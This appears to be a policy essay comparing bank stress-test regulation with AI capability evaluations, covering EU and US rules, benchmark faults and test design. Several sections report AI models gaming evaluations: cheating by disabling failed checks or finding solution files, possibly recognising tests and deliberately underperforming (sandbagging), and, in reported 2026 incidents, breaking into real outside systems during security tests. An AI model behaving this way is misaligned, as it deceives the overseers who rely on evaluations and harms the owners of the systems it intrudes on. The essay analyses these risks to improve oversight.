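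Banks needed only the date for this, not the Fed's equations, so keeping the models secret couldn't prevent it. The change probably helps banks less now. Before 2020, a bank had to stay above a minimum ratio throughout the hypothetical crisis, so a higher starting ratio helped it pass. The buffer now depends on how far the ratio falls. A bank that starts one percentage point higher will usually end about one point higher, so its buffer stays about the same.

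European banks run the common scenario through their own models, so they have had another option, which is to change the model. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) separates the change in banks' projected loan losses between the European tests of 2014 and 2016 into the effects of the new scenario, the banks' loans and the banks' models. Model changes tended to reduce projected losses most at the banks where the new scenario would have raised them most. Suppose the harsher scenario would have raised a bank's projected losses from €4 billion to €6 billion under its old model. If the bank changes its model and reports €4.5 billion, it has removed €1.5 billion of the €2 billion increase without changing its loans.

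Banks may have had good reasons for some of these changes, since they were also learning how to run the tests. But forecasting errors would not normally be largest where they help the bank most. The pattern resembles the understated risk estimates that banks produced for their capital requirements, and it is a warning about letting banks run their own models, the most obvious alternative to a secret official one. A bank with its own model doesn't have to guess how the regulator will measure its risk, and it can lower its measured risk by changing the model rather than its loans.

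### What publication could change

Nearly all of this evidence comes from years when the Fed withheld its models. Banks still became more alike, because they could respond to published results and to the Fed's general descriptions. Critics of publishing the models therefore can't cite this convergence as an effect of publication. Secrecy may have limited the convergence, though, since nobody knows how much more alike banks would have become if they had seen the equations, so supporters can't conclude that publication will do no further harm.

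Banks have had little time to show whether publication changes their behaviour. The Fed published its models in October 2025, and the 2026 test used balance sheets from the end of 2025. A bank can rearrange its trading positions in two months, but it needs much longer to change its loan book. The Fed had also frozen the buffers until 2027, so banks had less to gain from a better result in 2026.

When the data arrive, they will be easy to misread. If banks increase their office lending after seeing that the published model projects low losses on it, they may be exploiting a risk the model misses, or they may be making sound loans they had avoided because they couldn't predict how the Fed would treat them. Leitner and Williams's theory predicts both responses, which would look the same at first. Researchers could begin to tell them apart by checking whether the banks' own default estimates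 were higher than the Fed's for the loans that grew fastest. A firmer answer would have to wait until enough of those loans had defaulted or been repaid.

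## Which of these problems recur in AI capability assessment

Neither the European Union nor the United States makes every AI developer run the same capability assessment, so no regulator has yet tested the whole banking argument. But Europe has written common standards for assessments, the American government has built a benchmark, and government institutes in several countries have begun to agree on methods. Some of the problems that banks had under common risk models could therefore recur in AI testing, although others depend on features of banking that AI testing lacks.

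### How much the rules prescribe

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models. A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, and companies may prove compliance in other ways (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

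That chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets a standard for tests but doesn't prescribe specific ones. Developers must carry out "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations that suit the model and the risk, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. They can use question sets, simulated tasks, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps people do something harmful. They also define their own risk tiers and decide, with a safety margin, whether a risk is acceptable. The nearest equivalent in banking is the internal model, though the Basel rules gave banks less discretion because they fixed the confidence level and the time horizon.

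The Code is more specific about testing conditions. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The developer then sends the EU's AI Office all the relevant results, a description of the methods, and at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office can therefore compare developers' methods, much as supervisors compare banks' models. But supervisors gave every bank the same hypothetical portfolio, whereas each developer tests its own model, so a difference in results may come from the model or the method.

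The American approach is closer to a single official test. An executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop, within 60 days, a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the developer of such a model may choose to give the government early access for up to 30 days. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the framework by its deadline.

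Outsiders know little more than that. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, points out that because the benchmark is classified, developers will probably have to ask the government whether their models are covered. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) writes that the framework was still unpublished in October and that it was unclear which models it covered. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details. Developers may also have less choice than the word "voluntary" implies, as the title of Conner's article suggests.

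Government institutes in nine countries and the European Union have agreed on common, non-binding guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Firmer rules may follow, since News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits by AI evaluators.

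### Joint selling has no counterpart

Banks sold together because each bank's sales lowered the price, and the lower price raised every other bank's measured risk. A capability assessment has no such feedback loop. If one developer's model does badly on a safety test and the developer delays its release, the other developers' results stay the same. Even if five developers delayed their models in the same week, the models would be no more dangerous.

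The European Code does link developers in one way. It exempts a model from its security requirements if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. When a company makes a strong model free to download, several rivals may no longer have to protect their weaker models from theft. This doesn't reinforce itself as selling does, because a thief gains little from stealing a model weaker than a free one. It becomes a problem only if the tests overrate the free model and developers stop protecting models that are actually stronger.

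A feedback loop could arise once many organisations use AI agents, which are models that take actions rather than just answer questions. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who both work at the Federal Reserve, draw the comparison with banking in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They treat a model shared by many agents as a common exposure that diversification cannot remove.

Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of a harmful fault. If the faults are unrelated, one agent fails on average, and all 100 almost never fail together. If the fault is in a model they all share, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail at once, and adding more agents doesn't reduce that chance. Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that react to one another, which can multiply the harm.

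Their paper is preliminary, its numbers are illustrative, and it deals with agents in use rather than tests before release. It is still relevant to testing, because if a test misses a dangerous capability in a model, every agent built on that model has it. If many organisations relied on one developer's model, their agents could all share the missed capability even if each developer used a different test.

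### When a shared blind spot is worse

A common test can miss a danger it wasn't designed to measure. The American tests are cybersecurity assessments, so they could give a low score to a model that would help someone make a biological weapon. The European Code names four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

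When a capital rule underestimated the risk of an asset, banks could earn more by buying more of it. AI developers probably have a weaker incentive to exploit such errors. If a test fails to detect that a model can provide information about pathogens, the model doesn't earn more as a result, but its developer can save the cost of safeguards and release it sooner.

How the harm adds up also matters. Suppose five developers each finish a dangerous model, and every available test has a 20% chance of missing the danger. The developers can each use a different test, with unrelated errors, or all use the same one, which misses the danger in all five models or in none.

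| Outcome | A different test for each developer | One common test |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of dangerous models missed | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of missing at least one | 67% | 20% |
| Chance of missing all five | 0.03% | 20% |

The bank literature is mainly concerned with the last row, because an economy can cope with one failed bank if the others still lend. By that measure, different tests are much better. But a single dangerous AI model may be enough for a disaster if anyone can use it. In that case the middle row matters more, and the common test is better. The argument for diversity among banks therefore doesn't automatically apply to AI developers. This conclusion rests on the arithmetic and an assumption about harm, and no experiment has tested it.

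Diversity becomes more useful if developers share their results. With five different tests, the chance that at least one detects the danger is 99.97%, and the other developers could then re-examine their own models. Similarly, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on AI companies to let several independent organisations test their models from the inside and to encourage those organisations to share how their conclusions differ.

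Running several tests on every model helps more than giving each developer a different test. If testers run the same two tests on all five models, and the tests' errors are unrelated, the chance of missing any of them falls to 4%. In practice the errors are probably related, because testers use many of the same tools.

### What testers already share

The international guidance encourages testers to use common software such as Inspect and Moonshot, which run tests and record the results. This prevents many mistakes that testers would make if each wrote their own program, but a fault in the common software could affect everyone who uses it. Testers also use the same public benchmarks, and they often use a language model to grade the answers. If several testers use the same grading model, they will share its mistakes.

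Their guidance also has common origins. It builds on a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American government's AI testing centre. NIST (2026) had already noted that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of the centre's efforts. This doesn't prove that testers share a serious blind spot, but it means that the ten institutes' opinions are not fully independent.

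Testers sometimes receive a degraded copy of a model without knowing it, so the guidance advises them to compare early results with the developer's own scores or other published results and to investigate large differences. This advice could make results agree more than they should. Suppose a developer reports that its model solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks. A tester who gets 30% will look for a fault, while a tester who gets 50% may not, even if they and the developer have made the same mistake. The check is sensible, but it makes agreement with the developer weaker evidence that the developer is right.

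The similarity between several AI accidents in 2026 isn't, by itself, evidence of a shared cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express. A common supplier or common software could produce this pattern, but so could three companies independently making similar mistakes.

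### Two models and two sets of hacking tasks

The international network has run joint tests to learn how much a tester's method affects the result. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third and largest of these. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part of that exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

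In that part, the testers gave two models, which they called E and F, the same two sets of hacking exercises. They ran each task ten times and then varied one setting at a time. With the original instructions, the average success rates were:

| | Intercode | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Model E | 67.5% | 10.5% |
| Model F | 56.5% | 8.2% |

The choice of exercises affected the results more than anything else. If a regulator set a danger threshold at 50%, both models would exceed it on Intercode and neither would come close on Cybench. A regulator who prescribes a benchmark therefore has to set a threshold suited to that benchmark, and needs some evidence of how its scores relate to attacks on real systems.

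Most other settings mattered less than the testers had expected. They found no statistically significant effect from changing the instructions or taking away one of the models' tools. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on each attempt produced almost no additional successes. But one of the two models was sensitive to "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Its average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures, while the other model was hardly affected. A regulator that prescribed a high temperature for everyone would underestimate the first model and measure the second about right.

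Banks that apply one formula correctly to the same portfolio get nearly the same answer, but AI testers who follow one procedure may bring out most of what one model can do and much less of what another can. The international guidance therefore recommends that testers always grade answers the same way, but adapt the instructions and settings to each model when they want to know what it can do.

The joint test also revealed faults in the exercises. One Intercode task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its actual name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a file from the internet that a person could download with an ordinary browser but the models' computer couldn't reach. Both models failed that task every time.

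A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. If all those attempts had succeeded, Model E would have scored about 72% on Intercode and Model F about 74%, reversing their order. These scores are upper limits, because many of the attempts would have failed anyway and some keyword matches may be false alarms. But the results show that a faulty test can affect one model more than another, even under the same conditions.

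The exercise covered only two models, both openly released, and had wide margins of error, so it can't establish which settings matter in general. It provides stronger evidence that testers need to read the records of failed attempts before they trust a low score.

### High scores and low scores

Developers want low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities and high scores on ordinary benchmarks, so they would game the two differently. Much of the evidence about unreliable AI tests comes from ordinary benchmarks.

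A prominent example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real open-source projects. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. When a problem has both faults, a model that remembers the original solution will pass a test that wrongly rejects other correct ones, so its score partly measures memory.

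The same kind of contamination in a hacking test would make a model look more dangerous than it is. That could cause needless delay, but it is safer than underestimating the danger. Models can also inflate their scores by cheating. The international guidance mentions models that search for answers online, disable a check they have failed, or find solution files left in the test environment.

A developer that wants a low score can put little effort into testing its model. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of completing a cyberattack on each attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will record a success 20% of the time, while a tester who allows five and counts any success will do so 67% of the time. Poor instructions, too little computing time or missing tools also lower the score. So do safeguards that make the model refuse a task, and if an attacker could get around them, the score understates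 what the attacker could do with the model.

These choices resemble the ones that let banks with little capital report low risk estimates. A developer whose model is close to a threshold has a similar reason to choose the less demanding test. The European Code tries to prevent this by requiring developers to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with that requirement, including whether they reported results over five attempts. Such a comparison can reveal gaps in what developers disclose, but it can't show whether a developer lowered a score on purpose. Nobody has yet produced an AI equivalent of the bank studies that compared risk estimates with later defaults.

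The Code also gives developers a small incentive to show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, because they can then skip outside evaluation. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one, within a negligible margin of error, on simple benchmarks of general ability and of the relevant danger. But such a benchmark can't distinguish the earlier model from a much stronger one if both score 98% because the remaining questions are faulty. The Code requires up-to-date benchmarks and a safety margin, and it withholds the exemption if there are other grounds to think the new model is riskier. The exemption therefore depends heavily on the developer's judgement about its own model.

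### Models that recognise a test

The largest difference between assessing bank risk and assessing AI capability is that an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, even if its developer hasn't tried to game the test. A mortgage borrower doesn't default more or less often because a regulator is running a stress test.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 records of AI conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real case 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. The study did not measure whether models that recognise a test then hide what they can do.

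If a model did hold back, its score could fall well below its real ability. Suppose it can complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, recognises 80% of those as tests, and deliberately fails half of the ones it recognises. It would score 36%. Testers can sometimes catch this by reading the model's written reasoning, but the international guidance warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this unstated awareness is still an open research problem.

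In Anthropic's accidents, the models made the opposite mistake. They discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and attacked actual systems as though these were simulated. A test environment realistic enough to prevent one mistake may therefore make the other more dangerous if the environment is not properly sealed off.

A prescribed test might make recognition easier, since the same tasks or phrases would recur and would probably end up in training data. Keeping the tasks secret helps. Canada's AI safety institute recommends openness about a test's purpose and method but would withhold sensitive test data to avoid contamination and misuse, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

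The Federal Reserve's reasons for secrecy only partly apply to AI tests. The Fed worried that bankers would read its equations and change their business. Publishing an AI test can change what it measures more directly, because a developer may unknowingly train a model on the answers. Unlike the Fed's equations, some AI test questions also contain information about weapons or ways around safeguards, so publishing them could help attackers.

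Secrecy still makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find, as it did with the Fed's models. A classified benchmark could contain an error like the wrong file name in Intercode, and a developer who saw only the result might never discover it. The American testing centre has also stopped publishing reports and lacks a permanent leader, according to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026).

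### Would developers test less themselves?

The Fed feared that banks would neglect their own risk models if they could copy the Fed's. AI developers could likewise neglect their own testing if a government test result came to count as permission to release a model. A developer might then spend its testing budget on preparing for the official test and stop looking for dangers that test doesn't cover.

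The evidence that a regulator's common test makes firms' own assessments converge on it is weak in both banking and AI. Early studies of American stress tests found little sign that banks' own projections of loan losses had moved towards the Fed's. For AI, nobody has compared developers' internal testing before and after a regulator introduced a common test, and there has hardly been time to do so.

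AI developers also have their own reasons to keep testing, since they need to know what a model can do in order to improve and sell it. They can run tests during training, long before a government has access. But the commercial reasons are much stronger for some capabilities than for others. Developers will measure programming ability carefully whatever the regulator does, because customers will pay for better programming. Tests of how well a model could help with a chemical attack are the most likely to shrink once an official test has replaced them, because no legitimate customer pays for a more accurate estimate.

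The European Code partly protects against this by requiring open-ended testing. It also encourages developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, which saves money but could make their testing more alike. The classified American benchmark can't replace developers' own tests in the same way, because developers can't copy a test they haven't seen, but they could still treat a good result on it as a reason to do less testing of their own.

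Automation can also bias the choice of what to test. The international guidance warns that once testers decide to automate, they tend to choose capabilities that are easy to score over the ones they want to know about. A program can check whether a model has found a password more easily than whether the model's advice would help an inexperienced person run a laboratory. A regulator that prescribed only automated tests would spread this bias to every developer.

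### How quickly a test goes out of date

The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lost accuracy over several years because their regulator never re-estimated the model. AI tests can become outdated much faster. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) estimates models' "time horizon", which is how long a 
task takes a skilled human when a model completes it half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

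The chairs who led the drafting of the European Code's safety chapter recommended reviews on a regular schedule, such as every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. If METR's trend continued, the time horizon would grow about a hundredfold in the two years between reviews. It would grow by almost half during even a 60-day comment period, like the one the Fed recently opened on a stress test model.

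Better tests are also becoming more expensive. To set a human standard for 100 tasks that each take a skilled person 27 hours, METR or any other tester would have to pay for 2,700 hours of work, even with only one person per task. After two more doublings in task length, in about seven months, 100 tasks would take 10,800 hours. Testers can use fewer tasks, but the results are then less certain.

If an outdated test's tasks are too easy, every new model exceeds the threshold and the regulator can't tell which ones are most dangerous. An outdated method may also cause the test to underestimate every model's capabilities. The network's guidance of July 2026 mostly concerns tests in which a model answers questions. It leaves the special difficulties of testing AI agents to other documents, although agents can carry out a cyberattack step by step. According to AISI, network members will now work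 on further guidance with a particular focus on agents.

The think tank interface points out that such rules can be obsolete before they take effect if they are very specific, and can leave companies unsure how to comply if they are vague. The European Code's phrase "at least state-of-the-art" lets the standard rise without an amendment, but people can disagree about what currently meets it. The American order requires agencies to maintain their classified benchmark continuously (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). They can probably revise it faster than the Fed can revise its published models, because they don't have to put a classified test out for public comment, but outsiders won't know whether they have revised it.

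### Few developers and no record of losses

Bank regulators have many institutions to compare and many years of losses to learn from. The European Code's chairs assumed that its safety chapter would apply to only about five to 15 companies. With so few, a regulator can study each one closely, which reduces the need for a crude common formula. But the regulator can't learn much from averages, and two or three companies with the same mistaken method may account for a large share of the market.

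The bigger gap is that AI assessments can be checked against far fewer outcomes. A bank compares its VaR with its actual result on about 250 days a year, and even then a poor model can go undetected for a year. AI developers release a few major models a year. If the industry released ten models and each had a 26% chance of causing an obvious disaster, there would still be about a 5% chance that none did. Ten releases without a disaster therefore can't rule out a very high risk, and a regulator can learn even less from them if safeguards worked or no capable attacker happened to try. Nobody wants to wait for the worst disasters to find out whether an assessment works.

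Bank rules can work despite imperfect measurement because capital absorbs some of the loss when an estimate is wrong. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent of capital. In their model, detecting irreversible harm afterwards can't make up for failing to prevent it, though this result depends on their assumption that no reviewer can intercept the irreversible action.

The European Code's safety margin is the closest equivalent to a bank's capital cushion, and it has to allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability. The Basel Committee chose a multiplier of three for banks and could check it against the losses of more than 40 banks in the 1998 crisis. AI developers have no comparable record to help them decide how wide their margin should be.

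## What a regulator could prescribe and what it could leave open

A regulator has several options between one test for every AI developer and no rules at all. It could prescribe the test questions, only the method of testing, or only the dangers that developers must look for. It could also require several tests of each model and set a date on which each test expires. These designs leave developers different amounts of freedom, and the main dispute is over how far developers would use that freedom to make their models look safe.

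### The case for a common method

A developer that chooses its own test can try several and report the mildest result. Suppose two tests each miss a dangerous capability 10% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If a developer runs both and reports the milder result, then without falsifying anything, it will report a result that misses the capability 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²).

Developers have already made this kind of selection on ordinary benchmarks, where they want high scores. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that one leading lab tried 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. Nobody has shown that developers do the same with tests of dangerous capabilities, but their motive would be similar to that of the banks that understated their risk when short of capital.

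Outsiders can do little to correct a lenient test. Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) overstates the problem when it says that safety claims about AI rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select, since government institutes also test models.

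Even honest results may not be comparable. Two developers might both report a low risk when one assessed whether its model would help a lone amateur and the other assessed whether its model would help a trained team with a laboratory. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that such differences are not always visible, and compares them to those between ratings of companies' environmental and social records. Correlations between six agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and 38% of the divergence arose because the agencies had chosen to assess different things.

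Smaller regulators would probably gain the most from a common method. A country without its own testing institute can't easily judge whether a developer's own test was demanding, but it can compare a score on a familiar test with a threshold. At present such countries mostly rely on the developer's own assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 136 legal and policy provisions, of which 90 rely on self-assessment and 30 allow for an independent third party, with some offering both.

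### The case for several methods

The main objection to prescribing one method is that no existing method is good enough to make compulsory. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), experts lack a consensus on how to design assessments that stay valid as models improve. A regulator that picked one method would turn a provisional answer into a legal requirement, and testers would have less reason to look for a better one.

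*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues instead that outside testers are more numerous, more diverse and more independent than a developer's staff. Strictly, this supports having many testers, but much of their diversity would be wasted if they all had to use the same procedure. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends a portfolio of measures, because no single score captures a model's general ability, its reliability on long tasks and its tendency to misbehave.

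NIST also favours flexibility. Its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes how organisations can build customised assessments. But the framework is for organisations that want to know whether an AI system meets their goals, and they have no reason to fool themselves. It therefore gives little support to letting developers choose how to test their own models for dangers.

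These arguments show that one test isn't enough, but not that the developer should choose the others. A regulator could require several tests and have someone other than the developer select them. This would cost more and take longer, but it would satisfy much of the case for a common method, which is mostly about who chooses the test, and much of the case for plural methods, which is mostly about how many tests there are.

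### One published test for everyone

The simplest rule would give every developer the same published questions and the same threshold. This is the fairest design in one sense, because every developer knows what it will be tested on and anyone can rerun the test. Outsiders could also find faulty questions, like the one with the misnamed file in Intercode. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that publication also helps honest developers recognise the questions and filter them out of training data.

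Publishing a test also shows a dishonest developer what to hide. If the test had 200 questions about pathogens, a developer could train its model to fail those 200 and leave closely related knowledge intact. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) describes a compromise in which the questions are public but the answers are not. That makes it harder to inflate a score, but a developer could still use the questions to train its model to score low.

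Benchmark questions also often leak into training data by accident. In a study that Trask and colleagues cite, researchers examined 31 models and found strong evidence of leaks in about half of them.

In the bank precedent, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published every coefficient of their stress test and then never updated them. The Fed is now less rigid, because it publishes its models but changes the scenario every year. An AI regulator could similarly publish its procedure for writing test questions and keep the questions private. According to *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a published procedure stays useful longer than published questions.

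Public exercises such as Cybench come closest to this design, but only because many testers choose to use them.

### One method with unpublished questions

A regulator could instead run the same hidden questions on every model under the same conditions. NIST began a voluntary programme of this kind in July 2026. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), outside organisations supply unpublished data, developers submit models, and NIST scores every model by the same metrics and publishes a leaderboard.

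NIST's AI evaluation programme started with three tests and results from one model. The *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* list the tests' subjects as quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos, so the programme doesn't yet test for dangerous capabilities. The classified American cyber benchmark is closer to that subject, but outsiders can't tell how it works.

Hidden questions keep the results comparable and are harder to train for, but they make every developer depend on the one body that holds them. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that private testing can create bottlenecks, limit how often developers test their models, and put open-source projects at a disadvantage because of its cost. Repeated testing also makes secrecy less effective, because a developer that can submit ten versions of a model and see ten scores learns which changes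 lower the score. The regulator would therefore have to limit the number of attempts. If the questions don't cover a particular danger, the assessment will miss it in every model.

The Fed ran its stress test this way for more than a decade, and Leitner and Williams's theory gives conditions under which secrecy is the better policy. In their theory, a secret test makes a bank act on its own knowledge of an asset, which is better than the regulator's. That part of the argument may not carry over to AI, because a developer may not know what its new model can do until somebody tests it. The remaining advantage of secrecy is that the developer can't prepare the model for the questions.

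### Common definitions and a free choice of method

A regulator could also define the danger and leave the testing to developers. It might describe an attacker with basic training, $10,000 and a month, and set the threshold at a 20% chance that a model would enable this person to complete a specified cyberattack. Each developer would choose how to estimate that chance but would report the result in a standard form.

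If a regulator leaves the choice of test open, a developer can adopt a better one at once, and different tests may detect different dangers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* argues for a standard way of describing attackers, because developers could still disagree about which threats matter and others could see the disagreement. The European Code has a common list of risks and common reporting, but lets developers define their own risk tiers.

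Bank regulation is a discouraging precedent. Banks with internal models all had to estimate the probability that a borrower would default, yet banks with little capital gave lower estimates for the same borrowers. A common definition makes results look comparable even when some testers try much harder than others to find a model's capabilities.

Supervisors exposed such differences by giving every bank the same hypothetical portfolios. An AI regulator could do the same by asking each developer to run its test on one openly available model. Suppose that model succeeds at 40% of the tasks in developer A's test and 20% of those in developer B's. If A's new model then scores 50% and B's scores 45%, B's model is probably more capable, because B's test gives lower scores. The comparison is rough, since the same test setup can hold back one model much more than another. A developer could also put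 more effort into testing the open model than its own.

### A common core and the most worrying result

A regulator could combine these approaches by requiring a common test for every model, along with the developer's own tests and others chosen by an independent evaluator. The regulator would then use the most worrying result, much as the Fed counts the worse of two market shocks. The common test would make models comparable and, like the output floor in bank regulation, limit what a developer gains from a lenient test of its own.

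The two tests that each miss a dangerous capability 10% of the time might also each raise a false alarm about a safe model 5% of the time. If their errors are unrelated and an alarm from either test counts, both tests miss the danger in 1% of cases (10% × 10%). The rate of false alarms rises to 9.75%, because a safe model passes both tests in 90.25% of cases (95% × 95%).

| Tests and rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged |
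|---|---|---|
| One test | 10% | 5% |
| Two tests with unrelated errors, developer reports the milder result | 19% | 0.25% |
| Two tests with unrelated errors, either alarm counts | 1% | 9.75% |
| Two tests that miss the same models, either alarm counts | 10% | 5% to 9.75% |

The same two tests can therefore miss 19% or 1% of dangerous models, depending on who chooses which result counts. But if both tests miss the same models, the second adds only its cost and perhaps more false alarms.

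The number of false alarms per dangerous model caught depends on how common dangerous models are. If 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, the second test with unrelated errors catches 0.9 more of them on average and flags about 4.3 more safe ones. If only one in 100 is dangerous, the second test produces about 52 additional false alarms for each additional dangerous model it catches. Avoiding a disaster may justify that many false alarms, but their number is a good reason to respond to an alarm with a closer examination rather than an automatic ban.

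Regulators would struggle to find out whether two tests' errors are unrelated. Suppose they try both tests on 20 models known to be dangerous. Even if both tests miss the same 10% of such models, there is a 12% chance that the 20 include none of the models they miss. It seems safer to choose tests of visibly different kinds, such as an automated hacking exercise and a trial in which experts work with the model, than to choose two sets of questions that run on the same software.

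Counting the most worrying result also discourages developers from testing hard, because their own tests can only count against them. A developer whose test is the only one to raise an alarm would have been better off not running it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits with deep access to companies' non-public information, which would make it easier to notice that a developer had stopped looking for worrying results.

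The European Code already requires internal evaluations and, in most cases, outside ones, but it doesn't set a common core of evaluations or a rule that the worst result decides. The developer appoints the outside evaluator. If it can't find a qualified one after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, it may go ahead without one but must account for the added uncertainty.

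The evaluator's access matters as much as its choice of test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes three levels of access, ranging from only sending the model inputs and reading its outputs, with minimal information about it, to inspecting its inner workings. The paper notes that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so two evaluations could both satisfy the Code yet differ greatly in depth.

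An evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract also has a financial reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) considers a fund that companies would pay into without choosing their evaluators.

### A fixed date for replacement

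Any of these designs could include a date on which the current test expires. The regulator would then have to act to keep an old test in force, whereas the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to act to change one. A regular review, which the chairs of the European Code recommended, is weaker because it can end with no change.

A fixed date for introducing a harder test is fair in that every developer knows it, but it gives developers a reason to release models just before that date. The regulator could prevent this by retesting models already on the market.

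*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) favours continuously refreshed questions, and unpublished ones under strict access controls, because they last longer than a fixed set. But *Benchmark Contamination* warns that replacing one unvalidated test with another doesn't make the measurement valid. A deadline could make this problem worse if the regulator rushes out an unchecked replacement.

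Frequent replacement also makes it hard to compare models over time. Suppose a model scores 60% on one year's test and its successor scores 50% on the next year's. The score may have fallen because the successor is weaker or because the test is harder. A regulator can find out which by keeping some "anchor" questions in both tests. If the older model got 55% of the anchor questions right and the newer one 70%, the newer model is more capable and the test has become harder. The anchor questions need the most protection because they stay in use longest.

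### Who may see unpublished questions

An evaluator can keep test questions from the public more easily than from the developer. Most advanced models run only on computers that the developer controls, so an evaluator who sends a model a question gives the developer the question too. The evaluator could ask for a copy of the model, but developers guard copies closely.

Evaluators usually rely on a developer's promise to keep their tests private. Developers that sign the European Code agree not to store or analyse evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, according to the text that the Future of Life Institute hosts. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark for AI agents that operate computers through the screen, is stricter and allows the private part of the test to go ahead only if the model's operator can give an adequate guarantee. For official evaluations, the European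 Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to make a developer switch off logging and to request a copy of the model. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Trask and colleagues tried to replace the promise with hardware. They used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Each side first checks a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave. The developer then sends in its model, the evaluator sends in its questions, and the enclave runs the test and releases the results both sides have agreed on.

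The pilot tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions from the AILuminate benchmark about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. No model had been exposed to these questions before. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit, encrypted the questions and judged the answers.

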